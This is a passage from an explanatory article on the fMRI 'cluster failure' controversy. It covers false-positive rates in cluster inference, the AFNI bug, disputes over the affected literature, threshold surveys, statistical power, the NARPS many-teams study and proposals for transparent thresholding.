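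Permutation worked well whenever Eklund and colleagues compared two groups. With one group it sometimes failed, and the Oulu scans gave the worst results. The team first suspected outliers, since reversing signs is valid only if the noise is symmetrical around zero. In *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018), they tried six remedies, including making the data more symmetrical, reducing the influence of outliers and correcting more thoroughly for head movement. Some helped in some settings, but none worked for all three sets of scans.

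They then mapped where the false clusters occurred. In the Oulu scans, many lay near the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein along the top of the brain. The signal there fluctuated strongly enough to match the pretended tasks by chance, and it did so in the same place in many people. Reversing signs can't account for an effect that most of the group shares. Comparing two groups avoids this problem because the vein affects both groups and its effect cancels out. The Oulu voxels were also twice the volume of the Beijing ones, and larger voxels are more prone to noise from blood vessels and breathing.

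Eklund and colleagues removed the artefacts with a program called ICA FIX, which splits each scan into components, uses a trained classifier to decide which are noise, and subtracts those. The Beijing results were already close to 5% and moved closer. For Cambridge, they had to combine the cleaning with a two-sided test, which looks for decreases in the signal as well as increases. For Oulu, they also had to retrain the classifier on hand-labelled components from ten people. After these changes, the permutation test's error rate was about 5% on all three sets of scans.

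FSL's ordinary cluster test still had too high an error rate after the same cleaning. This is good evidence of two separate problems. The vein artefact affected every one-group test, while the wrong assumptions about the noise affected only the tests that relied on them.

### The AFNI bug

AFNI uses simulation rather than the random-field formula for clusters. Its program 3dClustSim fills a three-dimensional grid with random numbers, smooths them to match the real scans, applies the cluster-defining threshold and counts the clusters of each size. Smoothing reduces the spread of the numbers, so the program has to scale them back up before it applies the threshold.

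For 15 years, AFNI's 3dClustSim made a small error in its smoothing. Near the edges of the grid, it included zeros from outside the grid, which made the scaling wrong and the minimum cluster size for significance a little too small. Because AFNI's code is public, Eklund and Nichols could investigate why its error rates were higher than those of the other packages, and they noticed the mistake while doing so. Robert Cox corrected it in May 2015, and AFNI's change log lists the correction as minor.

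The bug was a separate problem from the wrong noise model, and a much smaller one. In one comparison from the 2016 paper, fixing the bug lowered AFNI's error rate from 31.0% to 27.1% at a threshold of p = 0.01, and from 11.5% to 8.6% at p = 0.001. In their own comparison, Cox and colleagues found reductions of about 3 to 5 percentage points at the looser threshold and 1 to 2 at the stricter one.

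The 2016 paper by Eklund and colleagues originally said that its results questioned the validity of some 40,000 studies, a claim they soon corrected. *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data* (Brown and Behrmann, 2017) says that journalists turned that sentence into headlines about a software bug that had made fMRI results wrong. Eklund and colleagues regretted the focus on the bug and agreed with Cox and colleagues that it had only a minor effect.

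### How bad was the typical case?

Cox and colleagues objected most strongly to the 70% figure. It was the worst result from more than 3,000 combinations of settings, and came from one group of 40 people from Oulu, analysed in FSL with 4 millimetres of smoothing and a threshold of p = 0.01. The critics wrote that, by the same standard, the permutation test should have been described as producing "up to 40%" false positives. They thought medians or typical ranges would have been fairer.

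Eklund and colleagues conceded that the figure gave too pessimistic a view, though they had chosen it to show how severe the problem could be. Nichols had also put the error rates at the looser threshold at 50% or more in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a post on his NISOx blog. The typical range of 15–40% is a better summary, but it is still three to eight times the rate researchers thought they were getting.

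At the stricter threshold, the excess of false positives was often small, and Cox and colleagues argued that it affected only clusters barely large enough to be significant. But in the 2018 follow-up, many false clusters were well above the minimum size for significance. Eklund and colleagues ran 18,000 one-group analyses in FSL at a threshold of p = 0.001 and varied the cutoff for the corrected p-value. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.025 should have halved the number of analyses with false positives, but it removed only 12% of them. Lowering it to 0.01 should have removed 80% but removed only 31%.

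Cox and colleagues also reran part of the study in AFNI with the bug corrected and the long tail added to the noise model. Error rates fell in every setting, but at p = 0.01 they often remained above 5%, especially for pretend tasks in long blocks. Cox and colleagues think this is partly because slow fluctuations in the scanner signal are smoother across the brain than fast ones, so a single estimate of smoothness does not suit every experiment. Assuming a bell curve was therefore an important cause of the inflated error rates, but not the only one.

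### Was the failure already known?

Flandin and Friston accepted the numbers but saw them as support for random field theory. They argued that tests of single voxels had controlled false positives, and that cluster tests had failed at a low threshold, where the theory was never meant to be accurate. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that if clusters contain more than one peak, the threshold is probably too low. A threshold of p = 0.001 is usually high enough.

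Flandin and Friston are right that statisticians knew of this weakness, but many users did not. The default threshold was p = 0.001 in SPM, their own software, but p = 0.01 in FSL, and AFNI left the choice to the user. An FSL user who accepted the default was using the method at a threshold where its own theory predicted inexact results.

Flandin and Friston also repeated one of the analyses, comparing two random groups of ten people from Beijing in SPM at p = 0.001, and got acceptable error rates. But they had changed the voxel spacing too. When software aligns a brain to the standard template, it redraws the scan on a new grid of voxels. Eklund and colleagues had used the default spacing of 2 millimetres, while Flandin and Friston used 3, which is closer to the size of the original voxels.

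Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cluster failure*, showed that the choice of voxel size affects the results. They took resting scans of 47 people, with original voxels of 3 by 3 by 4 millimetres, resampled them to progressively smaller voxels, and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task. Smaller voxels add no information, but SPM estimated the scans to be less smooth, which makes a cluster of a given volume seem less likely to have arisen by chance. The corrected p-values fell in all 47 people, on average to less than half their original size. Mueller and colleagues worried that researchers might keep reducing the voxel size until a result became significant.

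This finding strengthens the case against the standard tests. It also weakens Flandin and Friston's reanalysis as a rebuttal, since the coarser grid may explain part of the improvement. The evidence is limited, however, because most of it comes from analyses of single people. The 2018 follow-up mentions the grid's effect but includes no test of it.

### Were resting scans a fair test?

The psychologist Scott Slotnick challenged the basis of the study in a 2017 editorial. When people rest, they daydream and remember things, and a set of regions called the default network becomes more active. He argued that if the pretended tasks happened to match this activity, some of the "false" positives were real, and the study gave no reason to doubt the standard methods.

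Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, replied that private thoughts could produce a group result only if everyone had them at the same moments. They had also measured the noise left in task experiments after the effect of the task was removed, and it had the same long tail. Other researchers had found such a tail in scans of phantoms, the inanimate objects used to test scanners, so it can't come entirely from mental activity. Nichols and his colleagues had also randomly split people who did the same task into two halves and found the same error rates as with resting scans.

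Slotnick's explanation is especially hard to reconcile with the comparisons of two groups, where the standard cluster tests also produced too many false positives. If everyone's default network followed the made-up task, the effect would cancel out between two random halves of the same population.

The objection is stronger for one-group tests. *Accurate autocorrelation modeling substantially improves fMRI reliability* points out that the false clusters appeared mainly in the posterior cingulate cortex, which belongs to the default network, and concludes that resting scans are not perfect null data. It adds that task scans aren't either, because the real task can interfere with the pretend one. The vein artefact in the Oulu scans is another shared signal in data that should have contained none.

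Slotnick had tested his own program and found no false positives, but he used only one dataset. Nichols and colleagues inspected the program's code and found that it assumed the same bell curve as the other packages. The program also seemed to mishandle the edges of the grid, much as AFNI had.

Other critics attacked the pretend tasks. Flandin and Friston argued against giving everyone the same task timetable, because any signal that drifted the same way in every scan, such as one caused by the magnet settling in the first few seconds, could match it. The people who released the scans had already discarded the first five volumes of each, which answered the concern about the magnet. Slotnick objected that real experiments compare at least two conditions, whereas these had only one. Some critics also thought the events came too close together.

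To deal with the rest, Eklund and colleagues designed two new experiments for the 2018 follow-up, each comparing two pretend tasks. In the Beijing scans, each task had 13 events of 3 to 7 seconds, with 11 to 13 seconds of rest between events. Everyone had the same timetable in the first experiment, while the order and timing were random for each person in the second. They also ran AFNI with its improved noise model, which has a long tail. The error rates were no lower than before, and with random timetables they were, if anything, slightly higher. In one group of 40 people from Beijing, at a threshold of p = 0.001, the permutation test's error rate stayed fairly close to 5%, while the standard tests in all three packages still gave too many false positives.

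## How much of the published research was affected?

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson wrote in *Cluster failure* (2016) that their results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies". That figure was an estimate of the entire fMRI literature, so it included papers that had never used cluster inference and some that contained no original data. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) lists some of the headlines that followed, including those in Wired and ScienceAlert about 15 years of doubtful research and in Motherboard about tens of thousands of flawed studies. The 15 years was the age of the AFNI bug, which had a minor effect on one package.

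Neuroskeptic considered the problem very serious but noted that it concerned only activation maps. It probably did not affect studies of functional connectivity, which look for regions whose signals rise and fall together, or studies that compare patterns across many voxels.

In July 2016, Nichols wrote on his blog, NISOx, "There is one number I regret: 40,000." He and his colleagues asked the journal, PNAS, to correct two sentences. PNAS first declined because the change concerned interpretation, not fact, but then agreed and published the correction by mid-August. The paper now questions the validity of "a number of fMRI studies" and warns mainly about weakly significant results. News of the correction spread more slowly than the original claim, and on 28 August the New York Times ran an opinion article headed "Do you believe in God, or is that a software glitch?"

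### How the counts were made

Nichols calculated a replacement for the 40,000 figure by multiplying the number of results from a PubMed search by percentages from two surveys. Joshua Carp, a graduate student at the University of Michigan, had counted how many papers contained original data and how many corrected for multiple comparisons. Woo and colleagues had counted how many used cluster inference, and at which cluster-defining threshold. In 2018 Eklund and colleagues repeated the calculation with a search limited to human studies that mentioned the brain.

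| Step | Share kept | 2016 count | 2018 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers found in PubMed | | 40,000 | 23,000 |
| Contain original data | 80% | 32,000 | (step left out) |
| Correct for multiple comparisons | 59% | 18,880 | 13,570 |
| Use cluster inference | 79% | 14,915 | 10,720 |
| Use a threshold of p = 0.01 or looser | 24% | 3,579 | 2,573 |

These calculations are the sources of the "about 3,500" and "about 2,500" that later papers quote. The 2016 figure is about 11% of the papers with original data, and the 2018 figure is about 11% of all the papers found. The two percentages agree because both calculations use the same last three percentages, so the agreement doesn't make either estimate more reliable. The 2018 figure is lower only because the search found fewer papers, and excluding those without original data would lower it further, to about 2,060.

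Whether a study used a loose threshold depended largely on its software. In Woo and colleagues' data, 53 of 68 FSL studies used a threshold of 0.01 or looser, compared with 28 of 298 SPM studies, which matches the packages' default settings.

The count of 3,500 covers only papers that used the worst setting. It omits roughly 2,500 papers that used a threshold of 0.005, which lies between the two that Eklund and colleagues tested. It also omits nearly 9,000 that used 0.001 or stricter, which often still produced too many false positives, though the excess was smaller. The count is slightly too high in one respect, because it includes a few papers that used permutation tests.

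The largest omission is papers that never corrected their p-values. The calculation excludes them at the third step because they can't have a faulty correction. Nichols estimated that there were about 13,000, nearly four times as many as used the loose threshold. Some may have tested only one region, but he thought very few had just a single test to run. Failing to correct, the error that the dead salmon had made famous, was therefore probably more common than the faulty correction that made headlines in 2016.

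Nichols called the exercise "rough-and-ready", and the two surveys behind it disagree. In Carp's sample, 41% of papers reported no formal correction, compared with 6% in Woo and colleagues' sample. Using 6% in the 2016 calculation raises the number of papers with the loose threshold to about 5,700 and lowers the number without correction to about 1,900. Together, the two groups make up 52% of papers with original data if Carp's figure is used, and 24% if Woo and colleagues' is used. On these estimates, roughly a quarter to a half of the literature used a method with poor control of false positives, which is much less than the original claim implied but much more than 3,500 papers.

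### Surveys of practice

Carp's sample was the broadest of its time. *Most brain imaging papers fail to provide enough methodological detail* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that he found 1,392 open-access papers and examined a random 241 of them, from 68 journals. Of the papers that reported a formal correction, nearly a third did not name the method. Only 21.6% explained when the researchers would discard data because of head movement. Carp also counted 207 different combinations of analysis methods, almost one per paper. With so many options, researchers could try several and report the most favourable result. Carp had no evidence that they did so, and attributed the poor reporting to the norms of the field.

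Other surveys covered narrower groups of papers. Guo, Parlar and colleagues (2014) read 100 clinical studies for *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies*, and *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* included 388 papers on task experiments.

| Survey | Papers examined | Published | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
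| Carp | 241, in 68 journals | 2007–2012 | 41% |
| Bennett and colleagues | 490, in 5 journals | 2008 | 29% |
| Guo and colleagues | 100, in 6 leading journals | 2010–2011 | 19% |
| Woo and colleagues | 814, in 7 leading journals | 2010–2011 | 6% |
| *An Updated Survey* | 388, in 125 journals | 2017 | 4.4% |

The surveys chose their papers differently, so the last column is not clear evidence of steady progress. Woo and colleagues, for example, excluded any study whose threshold or correction method they could not determine, which probably removed some of the worst studies. The 2017 survey recorded only the strictest threshold a paper used for its main results. Even so, it covered more journals than Carp's, so the fall from 41% to 4.4% probably reflects a real change in practice.

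Cluster thresholds hardly changed. Of the 270 papers in the 2017 survey that used cluster inference, 27% set the threshold at 0.01 or looser, compared with 24% in Woo and colleagues' sample. Among FSL users, 23% chose 0.001 or stricter, up from 20%. Only six of the 270 papers used a permutation test. The survey stopped in July 2017, about a year after *Cluster failure* appeared, and many of the papers must have been in preparation before then, so it is not a fair test of whether researchers listened to Eklund and colleagues.

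Studies in the 2017 survey were also still small, with a median sample of 33 people, and more than a third had 25 or fewer. Small studies did not use looser thresholds than large ones, which rules out one possible source of extra false positives, but they still had low statistical power.

Some researchers were still using uncorrected thresholds in 2019–2022. Yeung (2024), in *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)*, examined 225 papers from those years that cited the best-known defence of such thresholds. Of these, 152 cited it to justify their own threshold, and 108 of the 152 combined an uncorrected p-value with a minimum cluster size. Only 30 used a combination that Lieberman and Cunningham had recommended, and none of the 108 also matched the voxel size and smoothing in the simulation behind the recommendation. At least 14 had used software to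 calculate the minimum cluster size, which can be a legitimate correction.

Yeung selected these papers because they cited the main defence of the practice, so they can't show how common the practice is. For the field as a whole, Yeung still relied on the 4.4% figure from 2017.

### From error rates to false findings

Knowing how many papers used a weak method does not tell us how many of their findings are false. Even the worst familywise error rate in *Cluster failure*, 70%, does not give the share of reported clusters that are false, because that share also depends on how many real ones the study finds:

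share of false findings = F / (F + R × power)

- F is the average number of false clusters per study. If false clusters arise independently, F = −ln(1 − familywise error rate), which is 1.2 for an error rate of 70%, 0.36 for 30% and 0.05 for 5%.
- R is the number of regions that truly respond to the task.
- Power is the chance that the test detects each of those regions.

The table applies the formula to invented but plausible studies. The last three columns give the share of all reported clusters that would be false if researchers ran many such studies.

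| Regions that truly respond | Power | Real clusters found | Error rate 70% | Error rate 30% | Error rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 16 | 7% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 20% | 4 | 23% | 8% | 1% |
| 5 | 80% | 4 | 23% | 8% | 1% |
| 5 | 20% | 1 | 55% | 26% | 5% |
| 0 | – | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When a task strongly activates much of the brain, as watching a film does, a study finds so many real clusters that false ones make up only a small share of the results, even if the test is very poor. Low power raises that share just as a scarcity of real effects does, because both reduce the number of real clusters found. If no region responds, every reported cluster is false, and even a perfect correction can only make such findings rarer.

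It is possible for 70% of the findings in a literature to be false, but only under pessimistic assumptions. Suppose that half of all studies look for effects that don't exist, and that the other half have five responding regions and 20% power. With an error rate of 70% in every study, 71% of the reported clusters would be false. With an error rate of 30%, within the typical range for the loose threshold, 42% would be. Nobody can calculate the actual share, because nobody knows how many of the effects researchers test are real.

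Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada (2017), in *Reevaluating "cluster failure" in fMRI*, reanalyzed real task data that Eklund and colleagues had used. They checked which clusters that were significant under the standard method would survive a permutation-based test that held the false discovery rate at 5%. Nearly all survived when the cluster-defining threshold was 0.001, but at 0.01 only clusters with a corrected p-value below about 0.00001 survived reliably.

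This is encouraging for the thousands of papers that used the stricter threshold, but the evidence comes from only a few experiments. Eklund and colleagues welcomed the result but warned that the cutoff of 0.00001 would probably depend on the software, scanner settings, smoothing and number of people.

### Which results to distrust

Nichols told the news site STAT, in an article that Scientific American republished, that only some of the 3,500 papers would have reached a wrong conclusion, and that finding out which would mean examining them one by one. For a reader faced with a single doubtful study, Eklund and colleagues set out four possibilities in their 2018 paper:

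- **Robust true positive:** the effect is real and would remain significant under a better method.
- **Fragile true positive:** the effect is real, but a better method would no longer find it significant in these data.
- **False positive:** the effect does not exist.
- **Idiosyncratic false positive:** the effect does not exist in the population the study sampled, but later studies find it in other populations.

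If a cluster disappears on reanalysis, the original study has lost its evidence for the effect, but the effect may still exist and be too weak for a small sample to detect. Usually nobody can do the reanalysis, because most laboratories did not archive or share their scans, so readers have to judge from the published paper.

Eklund and colleagues advised the most skepticism towards findings with no correction for multiple comparisons, followed by clusters found with a threshold of 0.01 whose corrected p-value is only just below 0.05. They also warned about any result of borderline significance, whatever the method, because a small change in the analysis could change whether it is significant. Large clusters with p-values far below 0.05 "could possibly survive" a better analysis.

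It is hard to say how far below the usual cutoff a corrected p-value should be. Tightening the cutoff to 0.01 removed few of FSL's false positives, so a corrected p-value of 0.01 from one of the standard cluster tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Kessler and colleagues' figure of 0.00001 suggests that readers might need a much lower p-value from a study that used the loose threshold.

### Did the critics harm the field?

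In a 2017 letter to PNAS, Brown and Behrmann complained that the paper's overstatements, and the press coverage that followed from them, had cast doubt on fMRI as a way of studying the brain and "possibly even caused damage" to cognitive neuroscience. As evidence they cited three alarming press articles but no lost funding or abandoned research, so the harm remains a reasonable suspicion. They agreed with much of what the critics said, including that researchers need to understand the statistics behind their software even when it is easy to use.

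In their reply, Eklund and colleagues said they had not meant to disparage any software package, and they spent more of the letter on data sharing. Other teams had been able to check and extend their results within months because the scans and code were public, whereas most of the studies now in doubt could not be checked this way. In 2018, Eklund and colleagues acknowledged that the original paper had "inadvertently implied" that a large, unspecified part of the literature was affected.

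The critics mistakenly put the number of affected papers at 40,000 and corrected it within about two months. The revised figure of 3,500 can also mislead if it is given alone, as it is in Brown and Behrmann's letter. In the blog post that gave that figure, Nichols also estimated that 13,000 papers had used no correction for multiple comparisons.

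## What did stricter testing fix, and what did it cost?

Researchers could soon avoid the faulty cluster tests without writing their own code. SPM and FSL users already had add-on programs for permutation tests, and AFNI's developers built these tests into its group-analysis program. By 2018, as Eklund and colleagues noted, all three major packages supported them. BrainVoyager, a smaller package, had added them in July 2017.

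Journals also issued guidelines, but these conflicted. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* summarises two sets from 2016. One called for a strict cluster-defining threshold, such as 0.001, unless researchers ran a permutation test. It also called for preregistration, which means publicly recording the planned analysis before carrying it out. The other called for a strict threshold only in studies of very small brain regions. It allowed looser thresholds elsewhere because studies with fewer than 50 people per group usually have little power, and it advised researchers to run fewer tests, for instance by analysing only regions of interest.

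By mid-2017, nearly all papers in the survey corrected for multiple comparisons, but only 47% of those that used cluster inference set the threshold at 0.001 or stricter. The other 53% used a looser threshold or did not report one, down from about 61% in Woo and colleagues' sample. Practice still varied widely by software, with 71% of SPM studies meeting the stricter standard, compared with 38% of AFNI studies and 23% of FSL studies. A few papers used odd values such as 0.0125, which could give the impression that researchers had adjusted the threshold until the cluster they wanted appeared. The survey did not record how many studies were preregistered or had shared their maps.

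Hardly any of these papers used permutation tests for their clusters. Mehler lists five arguments for the older, standard cluster test, provided that researchers set a suitable threshold. Two of them are that permutation takes far more computing time and that, with a threshold of 0.001, the standard test is often better at detecting small effects.

### The effects that strict tests miss

Most scientists consider it worse to report an effect that doesn't exist than to miss one that does. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* traces this view to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who wrote in 1925 that small effects would "escape notice" if there were too few data. Fisher's generation worked by hand on small datasets, mostly to confirm hypotheses they already had. An fMRI study searches the whole brain, and a cutoff strict enough to guard against false positives in that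 search makes researchers miss many real effects.

Suppose a region's average contrast is half a standard deviation (a Cohen's d of 0.5, by convention a medium effect) and a study scans 20 people. A one-sided test with a cutoff of 0.05 will detect the effect about 70% of the time. This falls to about 30% with a cutoff of 0.005, about 13% with 0.001, and well below 1% with a Bonferroni correction for 60,000 voxels.

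In *Type I and Type II error concerns in fMRI research*, Matthew Lieberman and William Cunningham used this tradeoff to argue against strict thresholds. They argued that thresholds had become steadily stricter over the previous decade, and that this had biased the field as well as causing it to miss discoveries. Because only large effects survive a strict threshold, researchers detect sensory and motor processes more easily than complex thoughts and feelings. Strict thresholds also weaken meta-analyses, many of which pool the coordinates that papers report. If a region falls just short of the threshold in ten studies, none of them will report it, and the meta-analysis will miss it.

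The tradeoff is real, but it does not justify the fixed ten-voxel rule that the two recommended. Bennett and colleagues objected to a similar rule because researchers applied it to datasets of both 10,000 and 60,000 voxels. A single uncorrected cutoff can't strike the same balance between false positives and false negatives at both sizes.

The debate after 2016 had the same imbalance. Noble, Scheinost and Constable (2020), in *Cluster failure or power failure*, pointed out that Eklund and colleagues had concentrated on false positives, though researchers also need to know how often a test misses real effects. That is harder to measure because it requires knowing which effects are real. In 2022 Noble, Mejia and colleagues, in *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference*, addressed this problem with Human Connectome Project scans of about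 1,000 people at rest and during seven tasks. They treated the difference between task and rest in the full sample as the truth. They then drew 500 random groups of 40, 80 or 120 people and counted how often each statistical method detected a true difference in the right direction.

Their data were not activation maps. They divided the brain into 268 regions and measured the connection between each pair, meaning how closely the two signals rise and fall together, which gives 35,778 connections per person. A cluster in this study is a group of significant connections that link up through shared regions. The table shows the power of some of the methods to detect a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5) with 40 people:

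| What the method tests | Error rate it controls | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Single connections | Familywise | 3% |
| Clusters of connections | Familywise | 53% |
| Clusters, without a fixed first threshold | Familywise | 62% |
| Single connections | False discovery rate | 80% |
| Whole networks of connections | False discovery rate | 85% |

Most effects on single connections were smaller than this, so average power was lower. It ranged from 10% for single connections with familywise correction and 40 people to 65% with false discovery rate control and 120 people. Only tests of networks or the whole brain reached the usual target of 80%. Even with 120 people, far more than most laboratories scan, cluster tests fell short of that target for more than half of the connections. Switching from familywise correction to false discovery rate control helped about as much as doubling the number of people.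 For a medium-sized network effect, power was 85% with 40 people under false discovery rate control and 84% with 80 people under familywise correction.

Fewer than 1% of all detections went in the wrong direction, but the comparison favored lenient methods. In the full sample, 87% of connections differed significantly between task and rest, which left few places for false positives. Part of that difference arose because the resting scans were longer. A study of a subtle or non-existent effect would have much more room for false positives. The broadest test detected a difference every time, even with 40 people, but it also gives the least information. It can show only that connections somewhere in the brain change when people stop resting and do a task.

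### What a correction leaves open

A correction for multiple comparisons limits the false positives in one map. Before producing that map, researchers choose how to align the images, how much to smooth them, which nuisance variables to include and what shape of response to expect. If they try five analyses and publish the one that reaches significance, the correction doesn't cover the other four. With five independent analyses and an error rate of 5% each, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Analyses of the same scans produce similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

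Joshua Carp, who had surveyed reporting practices in fMRI, also estimated how many ways researchers could analyze an experiment. In *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds* (2012), he identified ten steps at which published studies differed, with two to four common options at each. Combining the options gave 6,912 pipelines, or complete sequences of analysis steps. Carp ran all of them on a single experiment and applied five kinds of correction to each result, which produced 34,560 maps. Many contrasts were significant in some pipelines but not in others.

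Carp's 6,912 pipelines can't show how much results vary in practice, because nobody would run that many in an ordinary study and many may be combinations that no laboratory would choose.

### Seventy teams and one dataset

*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020) reports the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS), in which 70 teams analysed the same scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles. All but one team had published fMRI research. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses, each linking activity in a named brain region to a feature of the gambles, such as the size of the possible gain. The organisers gave as few instructions as they could. They asked teams to analyse the data as they normally would, correct for multiple comparisons across the whole brain,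 and answer yes or no to each hypothesis.

| Hypotheses | Teams that answered yes, out of 70 |
|---|---|
| One hypothesis | 59 (84.3%) |
| Five hypotheses | 15 to 26 each (21.4–37.1%) |
| Three hypotheses | 4 each (5.7%) |

On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority on a given hypothesis; an even split would have been 50%. No two teams used the same pipeline. For every hypothesis, including the three that almost every team rejected, at least four teams found a significant result. A researcher who wanted a significant result could therefore have found a pipeline that produced one and that other specialists used in good faith.

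The organisers then looked for analysis choices that predicted the teams' answers. Teams with smoother maps answered yes more often. The amount of deliberate smoothing did not predict the answers by itself, so the smoothness came partly from other steps. The odds of a yes answer were nearly seven times as high for FSL users as for SPM users, and standard corrections produced more positive results than permutation and similar methods. Only the finding about smoothness held up clearly in a second analysis, so the findings about software and correction method are tentative.

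Some of the disagreement came from modeling mistakes, which correcting for multiple comparisons can't fix. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams submitted maps that were roughly the reverse of everyone else's. Four didn't properly separate the brain's response to the size of the gain from its response to the task as a whole, and two others included several overlapping predictors, which changed the meaning of the result.

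The study also tested whether researchers could predict the outcome. About six weeks after the teams submitted their answers, while those answers were still secret, 83 team members and 65 outside researchers received tokens worth $50 to trade in two separate prediction markets. They bet on the share of teams that would report a significant result for each hypothesis. The final prices implied that team members expected an average of 60% and outsiders 69%, but the actual average was about 28%.

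Team members at least ranked the hypotheses in nearly the right order (a correlation of 0.96), perhaps because they knew their own results and tended to bet in line with them. The outsiders' ranking was not significantly related to the real one. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that the markets had little statistical power because there were only nine hypotheses. Even so, both groups expected more than twice as many positive results as the teams had reported, and researchers with such expectations may treat a negative result as a sign of an error in the analysis.

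### How much did the teams really disagree?

The teams had also submitted their maps, both before and after applying a threshold. After the threshold, the maps had very little in common. For each hypothesis, the number of active voxels ranged from zero to tens of thousands, and the typical overlap between two teams' active areas was between 0 and 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match. Before the threshold, the maps were much more alike. The average correlation between two teams' maps was between 0.18 and 0.52, depending on the hypothesis, and between 0.44 and 0.85 within the largest group of similar teams.

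Taylor and colleagues focused on this second result in a reanalysis, *Highlight Results, Don't Hide Them* (2023). They found that most teams produced the same pattern of activity at different strengths. If the cutoff is 3.1, a team whose map peaks at 3.2 in the relevant region answers yes and a team whose map peaks at 3.0 answers no, although their results are practically identical. In a later paper, *Go Figure*, Taylor and colleagues complain that other researchers cite NARPS almost entirely as proof that fMRI results depend on who analyses them, and overlook the agreement that its organisers also reported.

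The organisers suspected that teams had answered differently because they used different corrections and drew the borders of brain regions differently. To test this, they applied one correction and one set of borders to every team's maps, and the answers varied about as much as before. Different cutoffs alone therefore can't explain the disagreement. Taylor and colleagues' explanation is still compatible with this result, because maps that share a pattern but differ in strength will fall on both sides of any cutoff.

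Of the 64 teams whose maps the organisers compared, half had a correlation above 0.7 with the average pattern, but three were below 0.2. All the teams worked from the same scans, and seventy analyses of the same pure noise would also produce similar maps, because the same chance fluctuations would appear in each. The similarity is therefore good evidence that the pipelines mostly do the same thing to the data, but not that the activity is real or that a new group of volunteers would show it.

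The organisers got a clearer answer by combining the maps than by counting how many teams supported each hypothesis. Their meta-analysis, which accounted for the teams' use of the same data, supported four of the nine hypotheses, including three that most teams had rejected. This suggests that many of the individual analyses had missed an effect, a risk of strict testing that Lieberman and Cunningham had warned about.

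Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues wanted researchers to routinely share unthresholded maps, data and code. They also supported preregistration, which stops a team from trying several pipelines and picking the result it prefers, but they recognised that another team would have committed itself to a different pipeline. Their main proposal was multiverse analysis, in which researchers run many pipelines on the same data and report how far the results agree.

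Statisticians are still working out how to combine maps from different analyses of the same data. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes ways to do this and applies them to 55 of the NARPS teams. The approach assumes that every pipeline is correct, which was not true of the full set of NARPS teams. Some variation also has causes other than the analysts' choices. *Controlling Variability in Neuroimaging Analysis Pipelines with Software Product Lines* (2026), which uses an open-source collection of NARPS pipelines to study variability systematically, cites evidence that the same analysis can give different results on different computers.

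### Showing what falls below the threshold

Taylor and colleagues want to change how brain maps are drawn instead. They recommend the faded style they used for their second dead salmon, with an outline around the significant regions. Other researchers had proposed this "transparent thresholding" in 2012, but few adopted it. By the time Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argued for it in *Nature Methods*, many software packages could draw such maps.

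In one example, from a test of attention, the faded map shows an active patch on the right side of the brain and a weaker response at the matching place on the left. The ordinary map shows only the patch on the right, so a reader would naturally conclude that the left side plays no part. The same ordinary map could also have come from data in which the left side showed nothing or the opposite response, or in which noise covered the whole image.

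The outlines can also shift when the sample changes by one person. Taylor and colleagues analysed 47 people from the NARPS data and then removed them one at a time. Dropping one person reduced the number of significant clusters by 25% in one case and increased it by 18% in another. One cluster vanished and then came back, while the faded maps barely changed.

Some of the researchers Taylor and colleagues spoke to worried that showing weak results would bring false positives back. The team replies that the outlined regions are exactly the same as before, and that hiding a cluster because its error rate is 5.01% instead of 5% is arbitrary. The formal result is unchanged, but a researcher who hoped to see activity in the amygdala can now point to a faint patch there, and Taylor and colleagues themselves suggest judging near-threshold regions in the light of prior knowledge. This gives back some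 of the freedom of interpretation that Farah had criticised in the swing-voter study. Taylor and colleagues also did not test whether readers understand faded maps better than ordinary ones.

Others argued that a shared threshold is at least fair, even if arbitrary, but the same cutoff is a much harder test for a study of 20 people than for one of 200, and some scanners are noisier than others. Some researchers also complained about clutter, fearing that they would have to discuss every faint blotch or spoil a simple story. Taylor and colleagues answer that papers already leave many significant regions undiscussed, and that readers ought to know if a map is full of artefacts. They accept that a map with a sharp cutoff is still useful for surgeons, who may need a definite border, but point out that anyone can make one from the faded version.

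An easier alternative would be to publish the usual picture and upload the full map for anyone who wants it. Taylor and colleagues favour uploading but doubt that many readers will make the effort to look. An early draft of their paper left out a well-known set of graphs and told readers to look it up online, to show how annoying this is. Their coauthors found it too frustrating, so they put the graphs back in.

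## Which findings and uses of fMRI survived?

Some fMRI findings never depended on where researchers set the statistical threshold. These effects are strong enough to see in one person and reappear when researchers scan that person again. Studies of brain injuries or studies using electrodes also support them. Most of these findings concern vision, language and movement. The claims that weakened were mainly about differences between people, or about feelings inferred from activity in an area of the brain.

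### Findings that hold in a single brain

The safest results are maps of the visual field. A volunteer stares at a dot while a chequered wedge rotates slowly around it. Each voxel in the visual cortex responds when the wedge crosses its own part of the scene, so the time of its peak signal shows the direction of that part from the dot. An expanding ring gives the distance from the centre of gaze in the same way. The signal lags behind the stimulus, which shifts every peak, but running the wedge clockwise and then anticlockwise cancels the shift. In 1995 Martin Sereno and colleagues used such maps to draw the borders between visual areas in individual people.

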